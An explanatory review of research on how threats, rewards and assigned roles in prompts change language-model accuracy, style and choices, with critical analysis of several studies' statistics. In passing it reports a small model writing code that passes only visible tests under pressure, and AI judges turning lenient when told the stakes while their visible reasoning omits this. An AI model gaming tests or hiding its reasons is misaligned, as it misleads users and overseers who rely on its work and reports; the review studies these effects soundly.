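# Why stated stakes and assigned roles change the behavior of language models

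## What are stated stakes and role prompts, and what would explain their effects?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a passage, and the surrounding software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The passage that a user or developer supplies is the prompt, and it often contains more than a task. *Stated stakes* are text in a prompt that describes the consequences of the answer, such as a threat, a reward, or harm to someone. A *role prompt* assigns the model an identity, as in "You are a chemist". Stakes and roles usually add nothing that would help a person work out the answer, yet including them sometimes changes the output.

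Suppose a user asks a model what happens to the pressure in a rigid, sealed tank of gas when it warms from 300 to 600 kelvin. The user could ask only that, add stakes ("If you get this wrong, we will shut you down"), or begin by assigning a role ("You are an expert physicist"). In all three cases, the correct answer is that the pressure doubles if the gas is close to ideal. Over many such questions, though, the three versions could differ in how often the model is right, how long its answers are, and their style, such as whether it writes out the gas law or just states the result. If the model can also act, stakes could affect which action it chooses. For example, a coding agent told that the client will cancel unless all tests pass could repair the program or edit the tests. These outcomes need separate measurement because an answer can use a physicist's vocabulary and still be wrong.

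The plain question is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a stated stake or role, because any added sentence changes the prompt's length and wording. Researchers therefore use a *matched control*, a comparison prompt that shares the length or the words of the tested prompt but lacks the feature under test. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of emotional wording in quantitative problems, found that emotional rewording lowered accuracy across eighteen models. To test whether rewording alone would do the same, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V3, paraphrase 900 problems at matching length without emotion. Accuracy then changed by about 1% on average, in no consistent direction. However, rewrites with gross but emotionally neutral content lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, so emotion words may not be the only kind of text that reduces it.

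### How a prompt passes through a model

Before any computation, software cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying models from the inside, describe the *residual stream* as the channel that connects the layers. It is a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. With some normalization steps left out, one layer does this to the vector x:

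x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a readout step turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. Because layers only add to the stream, its final state is a sum of contributions, and researchers can estimate how much each one pushed the model toward a given word.

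*Attention* moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads. At a given position, a head scores the relevance of each earlier position, then adds a mix of their information, weighted by the scores. The feed-forward layer, or *MLP*, works on each position separately. Researchers often liken it to a lookup memory because it detects a pattern in the vector and adds whatever training has associated with that pattern. For example, the vector for "Space Needle" may gain information related to Seattle.

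A threat at the start of a prompt can therefore affect the answer only through attention. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) makes this point about steering prompts in general. A change in the attention pattern would be expected whichever explanation of the threat's effect is correct, so finding one does little to help us choose between explanations.

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a *base model* only to predict text, using a very large collection of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or may continue with four more questions, as a worksheet would. Context alone can push it toward answering. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions.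 This stage is called *instruction tuning*, a term that here includes training on human preferences. It gives the model a default *persona*, called the *Assistant*. A persona is a character, with its traits and knowledge, in whose voice the model writes.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how deeply the second stage changes a model. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), a comparison of base and tuned models, cites earlier work in which tuning adjusted attention heads and rotated the feed-forward representations toward users' tasks. Marks and colleagues emphasize continuity, since tools that decompose a base model's activations typically still work on its tuned version. Both views can be right, because a model could keep most of its concepts while changing when it uses them.

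### Three explanations

According to the *character account*, a base model learns to simulate speakers because most text has one, and predicting that text well requires a model of who the speaker is, what they know and what they want. On this account, a role prompt changes which character the model simulates, while stated stakes change the state that character is in. The words "expert physicist" make the continuation resemble what physicists write, and a threat makes it resemble what a threatened person writes. Marks and colleagues hold a version of this view, though they are unsure how complete it is. A weakness of the account as a scientific hypothesis is that it can explain either a gain or a loss in accuracy, because frightened people sometimes concentrate and sometimes panic. To make it testable, its defenders would have to say beforehand which they expect from the character.

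The *tuning account* places the cause later, in instruction tuning, when a model learns how to respond to particular prompt wording. If urgent requests in the training examples tended to come with longer and more careful answers, the model would learn to respond to urgent wording that way without adopting a character, and "act as an expert" would function as an instruction about register. The evidence so far is indirect. *Automatic or Controlled?* reports that tuning shifts a model's default handling of repeated items from automatic to controlled processing. This shows that tuning can change quite basic habits, but not that threats work through such habits.

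According to the *salience account*, unusual or emotional words change behavior by drawing attention, largely regardless of what they mean. This is somewhat plausible because text with no relevant meaning can change scores. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) put strings of slashes or question marks into mathematics prompts. On a set of 500 problems, slashes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 72.4% to 75.0%, while question marks lowered it to 69.6%. Question marks raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy from 39.6% to 43.4%. The paper used the best-scoring length of each string, which makes the gains look larger, and found no unified pattern across models.

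In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant prompts that work. One model wrote 24 candidates, a filter rejected any that used vocabulary from the task, and the five best seeded the next round. With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, against 59.8% with the usual request to reason step by step. The smallest model tested showed no advantage (42.7% against 43.8%). These results support the salience account less than they appear to, because the search built its candidates out of tone, ritual and persona, among other things, so some of the winners may well have introduced a character. The researchers also used prompts about being first to make models favor the first answer option, which suggests that the meaning of the words still mattered.

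The three accounts come apart most clearly on four tests, at least in their simple forms:

| Account | Base model | Scrambled text | Reworded prompt, same meaning | Steering (adding a direction to the activations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Effect appears if the text makes clear who is speaking | Effect shrinks, unless the leftover words still identify a character | Effect persists | A persona or emotion direction imitates the effect; subtracting it weakens the prompt's effect |
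| Tuning | Little or no effect | Effect shrinks as familiar phrasing breaks up | Effect weakens as wording departs from the tuning examples | The direction works in the tuned model and poorly in its base model |
| Salience | Effect appears, since attention predates tuning | Effect largely survives | Effect fades if the new words are bland | A direction for the meaning does little; reducing attention to the conspicuous words removes the effect |

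None of these tests is as decisive as it looks in the table. A base model can fail to respond to a threat just because it hasn't treated the prompt as a conversation, so a fair comparison has to supply the dialogue format too. Results may also be a matter of degree. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's activations to guide which weights to prune to bring out a persona. On a measure of wealth-seeking, one variant of the method scored 66.0% in the base version of Llama 2 13B and 70.5% in the tuned version, while another scored 64.5% and 65.0%. A persona difference that exists before tuning and grows somewhat afterward fits the character account best, but the tuning account still explains part of it.

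Scrambling and rewording need separate columns because they affect a model very differently. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences internally. Agreement was about as high among sentences with the same meaning but different wording as across sentences with different meanings (0.50 against 0.48). It dropped when word lists without sentence structure replaced the sentences. Scrambling still preserves much of the meaning, however. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words of written-out reasoning for problems from a mathematics contest and had models extract the answer. Their accuracy was still between 62% and 90%, compared with less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. A scrambled threat likewise still contains "shut", "down"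 and "wrong". The salience account predicts that the scrambled threat will still have an effect, but a character account based on word meanings might predict the same, and only a random-word control can separate them.

Rewording has the opposite problem, since a paraphrase of a threat tends to keep its most striking words. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how models represent emotion, addresses this with two sets of emotional texts. One set of 80 texts names the emotion ("furious", "devastated"). The other has 96 short clinical vignettes that convey emotion through situation and behavior, without emotion words, and is paired with 96 neutral texts on the same topics. Someone studying stakes could similarly describe a patient whose dose depends on the answer, without using the words "urgent", "critical" or "die".

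The accounts can also be true together. Instruction tuning may work largely by setting which character a model adopts by default, in which case the tuning and character accounts describe different stages of one process. A conspicuous word may carry information about a character's situation to later positions. Different effects could also have different causes. A role prompt might change style through the character but hardly change accuracy, while a threat might disturb accuracy because it is distracting in a physics question. Experiments therefore have to establish how much each account contributes to a given effect.

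### Reading and changing activations

Behavioral tests compare only what comes out. To see what happens in between, researchers either read activations or change them.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as high stakes, from a model's activations. Researchers run labeled prompts through the model, save the residual-stream vector z from one layer, usually at the last token, and fit a rule such as ŷ = softmax(Wz), where ŷ is the predicted label and W is a matrix of weights. Training adjusts only W and leaves the model unchanged. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) built detectors for concepts such as harmfulness from as few as 64 labeled prompts.

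An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether any later layer uses it. Activations carry traces of almost everything in the prompt, including its language and length, so a probe for high stakes might have detected only the word "lawsuit". Zhang and colleagues write that "decodability is not causality" and rate the causal strength of probing as weak.

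Changing activations gives stronger evidence, and the simplest change starts from a *difference-of-means direction*. Researchers collect activations at the same layer and position for prompts that have the feature and for prompts that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ might be the average over 100 questions with a threat and μ₋ the average over the same questions with a neutral sentence of equal length. Without that neutral sentence, v would partly encode the presence of an extra sentence, and the same matched control that protects a behavioral test protects the direction. *Steering* then adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether behavior changes:

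h ← h + αv

The vector h is the residual stream at some position, and α sets how strongly to steer it. A negative α steers away from the feature. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, with μ₊ = (3, 1) and μ₋ = (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0), and steering h = (0, 4) with α = 0.5 gives (1, 4). Only the first number changes, because only the first number differs between μ₊ and μ₋.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent response modes, provides an example of a careful steering test. The researchers split 100 items into training and test halves, took v from layer 40, and added αv at every token position. The model always chose its most probable next token, so chance could not produce differences between outputs, and a run with α = 0 checked that the setup itself changed nothing. Even with such controls, researchers can conclude little from a failure to steer. *Where Steering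 Signals Come From* (2026) reports that, across three tuned models and four families of tasks, changing only the activations used to build the direction substantially changes whether steering succeeds. If a "fear" direction does nothing, it may have been built from the wrong tokens.

*Activation patching* copies part of the activations from one run into another to find which parts cause a difference in output. If F is the output of interest, say the probability of the right answer, and o the activation under test, the effect of patching in a different value õ is

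ΔF = F(with o replaced by õ) − F(with o left alone)

Zhang and colleagues retell the best-known example, which tested how a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one location at a time. The answer returned when they restored either early feed-forward layers at the landmark's name or later attention layers at the end of the sentence. To study roles, researchers could use the same question under "You are a physicist" and "You are a poet" as the two runs. The method takes a lot of computation because every location needs its own run.

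*Sparse autoencoders* address a different difficulty. Models represent more concepts than they have individual units, so one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

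where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many entries at once. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as x. Each entry is a *feature*, and with luck a person can read it: one is active on text about food, another on expressions of doubt. Each feature also has its own direction in the residual stream, so researchers can steer with it. The reconstruction is never exact, however, and whatever it leaves out is invisible to anyone who looks only at features.

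If steering a model along a "threat" direction lengthens its answers to plain questions just as a written threat does, the experiment shows that changing this activation changes behavior. It doesn't show that the written threat works through the same mechanism, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why steering works at all. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces the internal state that steering creates, though a prompt might still come close.

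Prompts also change activations unevenly across tokens, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte had models write answers under a steering prompt, fed the same answers back without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked what kind of transformation turns a model's activations under one prompt into its activations under another. A plain shift, which is all that steering adds, explained the largest share of the change, but matching the second prompt's behavior closely required maps that also rotate, stretch and mix dimensions. Their prompts switched the task, e.g., from naming a story's topic to naming its emotion, so the changes that stakes and roles cause may be simpler.

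Subtracting v tests more directly how a prompt produces its effect. If removing v from a run that contains the written threat also removes the threat's effect, then the threat was probably acting at least partly through v. The subtraction must also leave answers to plain questions intact, because damaging the model in general would remove the threat's effect too.

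## How much do threats, rewards and high stakes change a model's behavior?

Stated stakes have little effect on how often a model answers test questions correctly. They have larger effects on its choices, such as whether to gamble or admit that it doesn't know something. Their effect on how hard a model works is uncertain, mainly because the experiments are small and tend to mix stakes with instructions.

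### Where the practice came from

In 2023, ChatGPT users began to share prompts that promised the model a tip or threatened it with death. One popular demonstration took a longer answer as proof that tipping worked, although longer answers aren't necessarily better. In 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*

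The best-known early evidence that emotional appeals improve a model's answers came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. Their method, EmotionPrompt, ends a prompt with one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career". Across six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, they reported relative gains of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 115% on 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They also had 106 people rate GPT-4's open-ended answers, and found a 10.9% improvement across performance, truthfulness and responsibility.

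The average scores of the six models show where the two headline figures came from:

| Tasks | Original prompt | No added sentence | Average of 11 sentences | Best of 11 | Relative gain from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction | Human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction | Machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, with 5 examples | Human-written | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
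| Instruction Induction, with 5 examples | Machine-written | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench | Human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench | Machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 212.6% |

Averaging the last column gives 8.0% for Instruction Induction and 115% for BIG-Bench, matching the published figures. But that column compares the plain prompt with whichever sentence scored best. Scores vary somewhat with any change in wording, so the best of 11 sentences would beat the plain prompt even if none had a real effect. On average, the sentences raised Instruction Induction scores by between 0.1 and 2 points, but they lowered GPT-4's score without examples in the prompt from 80.75 to 78.96. The 115% also depends almost entirely on the last row, where the starting score was 2.39 on a scale that puts random guessing at 0 and human experts at 100.

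### Threats and tips on hard exam questions

Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran a much larger test of the same idea. They used two sets of questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. The second was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten options. They tested five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts, for a total of about 335,000 answers.

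One of the nine prompts was a baseline with nothing added. Another repeated the EmotionPrompt sentence about the user's career. Two offered tips, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Three threatened to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR. Of the two remaining, longer prompts, one imitated a forwarded email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The other told the model that it was an expert who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that good work would earn a billion dollars.

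Almost none of this changed average accuracy. On GPQA, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with a model's own baseline were statistically significant, and 4 of those 5 involved Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, the sentence about the user's career shifted that model's accuracy by 4 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.5. Since that interval extends only about 2.5 points either side of the estimate, the GPQA test was precise enough to detect an average effect of any practical size, at least in these models. On MMLU-Pro, 10 of the 40 comparisons were significant.

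The shutdown email did the clearest harm, sharply lowering both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro. The researchers found that the models were responding to the email instead of answering the question. This loosely fits the salience account, since the added text drew the models away from their task. The email's meaning probably mattered too, because it looked like a message that called for a reply.

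The clearest gain came from the cancer story, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by close to 10 points. No other model showed a comparable gain. It's hard to attribute this gain to the stakes, because the prompt also assigns an expert role and hints that the model should check its work. Comparing it with a version that kept the role and the hint but left out the mother, the money and the dead predecessor would show how much the stakes contributed.

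Some of the 15 significant results may also be due to chance. Eight prompts, five models and two question sets make 80 comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about 4 significant differences even if no prompt had any effect. The researchers mention no correction for this in their published summary. Under the simplest correction, which divides the threshold by 80 to give about 0.0006, the result for the career sentence (p = 0.002) would no longer be significant. The comparisons also aren't independent, because all eight for a given model and question set share one baseline. If that baseline were low by chance, several prompts would look helpful at once. Still, 15 is well above 4, and the email result shows that at least some of the differences are real.

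### Do threats help on particular questions?

Large effects on individual questions could cancel out in average accuracy. Meincke and colleagues report that some prompts raised accuracy on single GPQA questions by up to 36 percentage points and lowered it by up to 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest gain was 28 points and the largest drop was 35. They conclude that prompts have dramatic but unpredictable effects on individual questions. However, chance could produce swings of this size.

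Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the prompt. With 25 trials, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 points. The difference between two such measurements has a standard error of √2 × 10, or about 14 points. A gain of 36 points, or nine more correct answers out of 25, is about 2.5 standard errors. The exact probability of a gain at least that large by luck is about 0.8%.

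That would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had picked the question beforehand. But GPQA alone has 198 questions, and testing each with 8 prompts on 5 models gives 7,920 chances to find a large swing. If the model's true accuracy is about 50% in only a tenth of those cases, we should expect about six gains of 36 points or more from chance alone. Chance swings are smaller on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the difference falls to 8.5 points.

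This calculation assumes that each swing compares 25 answers with 25 answers. One reported swing, 35 points, doesn't quite fit, because such differences come in steps of 4 points. If the researchers pooled answers from several models, chance would explain less. A direct check would be to ask all the questions with the largest swings again under both prompts. Real effects would reappear at about the same size, while swings due to chance would mostly vanish.

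The main evidence on the other side is a study by Samancioglu (2025), which reports improvements of up to 1,336% under threat. The study covers 3,390 responses from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini across ten kinds of task and six kinds of threat. If the responses were evenly spread, there were only about 19 for each combination of model, task and threat. A gain of 1,336% multiplies a score by about 14, so if the measure has a maximum, the score must have started below 7% of it. As with EmotionPrompt's 115%, the percentage is large mostly because the starting score was low.

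### Emotional wording without a threat

Many threats and rewards are also emotional, so experiments on emotional wording help show which part of a threat could matter. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" for fear, before otherwise unchanged questions. They tested six emotions on six benchmarks, mainly with Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the baseline. Effects varied most on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, but no emotion was consistently best there.

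For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they added a fourth model and also tried rewriting the question itself in an emotional style. The ranges below cover all six emotions:

| Model | Accuracy with no emotion | With an emotional prefix | With an emotional rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97% | 94.62–95.42% | 88.36–93.47% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | 92.87–94.90% | 86.96–92.19% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00% | 94.62–95.12% | 87.18–93.32% |
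| Qwen3 | 93.93% | 93.74–94.15% | 86.66–92.65% |

In three of the four models, no prefix changed accuracy by more than half a point. The fourth, GPT-OSS, lost 1.8 points after an angry sentence. Emotional rewrites of the problem lowered accuracy far more, and surprise lowered it most in every model. The table has no neutral rewrites for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that loss came from the emotion. Neutral paraphrases had little effect in *TEMPER*, so emotion probably accounts for part of it. A stated stake is usually added to a question without changing its wording, so the prefix column is the better guide to what a threat would do.

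Zhao and colleagues also varied the intensity of the wording on a set of medical exam questions, from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid". Stronger wording changed accuracy very little and in no consistent direction. This is weak evidence against a simple version of the salience account, in which more striking words should disturb the model more, because "extremely" may not make a sentence much more conspicuous to a model.

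They then tested whether the small effects on individual questions were predictable. They trained a small network to choose one of the six emotions for each question, using a record of which emotions had led to correct answers on other questions. On all five benchmarks, this scored at least as high as using a single emotion throughout did on average, and often higher. So the variation between questions may not be pure noise. It may still have nothing to do with emotion, because a network choosing among six neutral sentences might do just as well by learning which wording suits which question.

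Emotional wording seems to affect tone more than correctness. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on prompts with added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure sentences. The largest change in accuracy was from 91% to 93%, with encouragement written by people. The tone of feedback on users' work changed much more. When GPT-4o mini compared two pieces of feedback on math solutions, it rated the one that followed machine-written encouragement as more positive 73% of the time, where no effect would give 50%. For poems, it rated the feedback that followed machine-written expressions of insecurity as more positive only 22% of the time. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

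### Effort and shortcuts

A threat that doesn't improve exam scores could still make a model work longer on an open-ended task. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten motivational prefixes on five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The 1,305 tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 7 for qualities such as completeness and apparent effort.

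Prefixes meant to motivate the models had mixed results. When they helped, they usually raised the grade for effort more than overall performance. The most dependable was a threat of losing money, which made answers longer and, in every model except Llama, improved effort and performance more than a promise of money did. Discouraging prefixes had more consistent effects, reducing effort, performance and answer length across the models.

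However, the discouraging text doesn't isolate motivation well. One version included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. A model that has learned to follow instructions would comply without simulating despair, as the tuning account predicts. The baseline also had no prefix, so the experiment lacks a matched control for the added text.

For agents, which act over many steps, effort is easier to observe. WUJI (2026), in *Trust Over Fear*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging and code-review tasks drawn from real bugs in a program of about 3,000 lines. In one condition the agent received only the task. In another, the system prompt threatened it with replacement, in phrases such as "Passive = fired". In the third, the prompt expressed trust in the agent's ability and judgment. Five runs of nine tasks under three conditions gave 135 sessions.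 The outcomes included the number of investigative steps and the number of "hidden" problems, meaning those that the task description hadn't mentioned:

| Condition | Steps per run | Hidden problems per run |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Fear | 30.8 (+12%) | 42.4 (+10%) |
| Trust | 48.0 (+74%) | 48.2 (+25%) |

WUJI concludes that fear has no effect on AI agents, because none of the differences between the fear and task-only conditions were significant. That conclusion is too strong, because the test could not have given a significant result with only five pairs. It was a two-tailed Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sign and rank of the differences between paired results. Even if results had been better with the fear prompt in all five pairs, the p-value would have been 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold. The data are compatible with no effect and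 also with a modest improvement.

The trust prompt did make a significant difference, but it also included a five-step debugging method and told the agent to verify its assumptions. The agent's extra steps may reflect that method rather than the trust. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same method, then threaten one and reassure the other. WUJI also designed the trust prompt, chose the tasks and decided which problems counted as hidden. An earlier experiment in the same paper is even harder to interpret because it reports 51 hidden problems for the trust prompt but only 33 problems in total.

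Pressure could also push a model to cheat. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four coding tasks that no program can solve, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time. The model could honestly say that the task was impossible, or it could cheat by writing code that passes only the visible tests. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, with 20 runs for each.

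Signs of a shortcut appeared in 11 of the 20 answers to a message labeled "pressure" and in none of the answers to a calm message. But the pressure message included the words "a narrow shortcut is acceptable". When the message instead threatened to cancel the project, only 2 of 20 runs showed signs of a shortcut. Honest admissions fell from 7 runs with the calm message to 2 with the threat, a difference that would occur by chance about one time in eight.

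The scoring makes even the large difference doubtful. Usman detected shortcuts by searching for phrases that included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", both of which appear in the pressure message. The phrases counted as signs of honesty included "cannot" and "general case", which appear in the calm message. A model that repeated part of its prompt would therefore have produced much of the pattern. Running the code gives a better measure. Three of the 20 programs written under pressure passed all the visible tests but not all the hidden ones, and none of the programs written under calm did. A difference like that would occur by chance about one time in four.

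### Choices and judgments

The answer to a physics question is the same no matter who suffers if the model gets it wrong. In many decisions, though, the stakes are part of the problem. Someone investing a pension fund, for example, should care about what happens to the pensioners if the investment fails. We should therefore expect stated stakes to change choices more than factual answers in any model that reads its prompt competently, whether or not it is playing a character who feels the pressure.

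Nahum and colleagues also had their five models choose between two tasks. Promising $1,000 for one task, or attaching a punishment to it, made the models substantially more likely to choose it, while calling a task futile made them avoid it. These effects were more consistent than the effects of the same kinds of text on the quality of the work. One explanation is that the model can infer from a reward or a penalty which task the user cares about. This would help it choose a task but not do it.

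Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested nine models on gambles, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the basic version, a model chooses between a sure payment and a coin flip that pays either 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing. By varying the sure payment, the researchers find the model's *certainty equivalent*, the amount at which it is indifferent between the two options. A model that maximizes its average payoff would switch at about 10 tokens, while a cautious one would accept less to avoid the risk.

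One experiment stated the gamble's payoffs in dollars and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average payoff for certainty when the average was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 from zero to about 8%. The largest gamble paid $5 million or $15 million, so Opus 5 would have accepted a guaranteed payment of roughly $8.5 million instead. Two smaller or older models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every payoff size.

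The researchers suggest that the newer models may be imitating the way people grow more cautious as sums rise, or that later training may have taught them to take more care when more is at stake. These explanations roughly match the character and tuning accounts. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it didn't include base models.

A second experiment comes closer to the threats and rewards that people write in prompts. The gamble stayed the same, but the models were briefly told what the tokens would determine: extra processors for an AI, stronger steering of its future answers toward helpfulness, or $10 per token for a person. Eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6, responded to at least one of these consequences. After correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of 42 usable contrasts showed a reliable shift, and 18 of the 20 were toward the sure payment. Gemini 3.8 Flash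 didn't respond to the processors or the steering, but its certainty equivalent fell by 0.67 tokens when the tokens meant money for a person.

Some of these shifts might come from adding any sentence at all. Mikaelson and colleagues provide a partial check. They added 31 different sentences, one at a time, to a basic gamble, including a note that a financial advisor would review the answer. Even with the most variable fifth of the results removed, Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by 0.9 tokens, so its responses to stated consequences are hard to distinguish from a general sensitivity to extra text. Gemini's varied by only 0.001 tokens in the same test, so its shift of 0.67 was almost certainly a response to the added text's content.

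Explicit consequences can also make a model's choices less sensitive to wording. In realistic scenarios where a bad outcome had a definite result, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, rewording the prompt shifted the models' choices by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale. The shifts were 0.15 to 0.24 where the bad outcome was only a smaller number, such as less revenue or fewer trips. The researchers tentatively suggest that a definite consequence gives the model one clear rule to follow, while with only a number the model has to decide each time whether to be cautious.

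A threat had a large effect on a current model in a different kind of judgment. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examined how models use a text to label facts about people, such as their occupation, age or country. When the text didn't contain the answer, the correct label was "cannot determine", even if the model remembered something about a person of that name. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the correct label 67.7% of the time. Adding one sentence that threatened it with evaluation lowered this to 49.8%, even though the sentence read as a demand for accuracy. Offering a reward for an answer also led to more labels from memory.

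When the text contradicted what the models remembered, none of the three tested (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) followed memory in more than 0.1% of answers under any prompt. Threats may therefore matter most when nothing else in the prompt determines the answer. This could also explain why a related version of GPT-5.6 ignored consequences in the token gambles, where comparing average payoffs determines the choice. An exam such as GPQA can't show this kind of change, because every question has a correct option and declining to answer is never right.

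The way high stakes are worded also affects a model's behavior. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal rights. They expressed the same probabilities either as gains or as losses, as when a doctor says that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die. Across seven models, the type of recommendation changed in 32.4% of the groups of matched prompts, more than it did when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were outright reversals. Converting the probabilities to a standard form removed much of the effect, so these models were probably responding more to how the numbers were presented than to the seriousness of the situation.

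Stakes can also change how a model judges other models. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges became more lenient when told the consequences of their verdicts, even when those consequences should have made them stricter. The judges' visible reasoning never mentioned the consequences.

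## How much does assigning a role change accuracy and style?

Assigning a role visibly changes how a model writes but has much less effect on accuracy. When researchers tell a model that it is an expert in the subject of a question, the share of correct answers usually changes by no more than one or two percentage points, and sometimes it falls. Some studies report far larger gains, but mostly on tasks where the role also made the model write out its reasoning, or may have affected whether scoring software could find the answer in its reply.

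### Conflicting early results

The best-known early gains came from Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They gave ChatGPT roles such as "an excellent math teacher", had it reply in character, and picked the best of several replies. They then placed the role prompt and the chosen reply before every question. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 sets of reasoning problems. It rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task where the model gives the last letter of each of several words.

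The gain depended mostly on whether ChatGPT was already writing out its steps. The role added 41 points on average on the three tasks where it wasn't, and about 3 on the other nine. The phrase "Let's think step by step", without a role, did better than the role on two of those three tasks, scoring 98.8% against 89.4% on tracking coin flips and 73.5% against 67.7% on tracking swapped objects. Kong and colleagues describe role-play as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning.

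On AQuA, the model scored 60.2% when assigned the role of a mathematician and 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer. The test has 254 questions, so the mathematician's lead was a single question, and expertise seems to have contributed little to the gain from assigning a role. As a "math rookie", however, the model scored only 45.3%, well below its result with no role.

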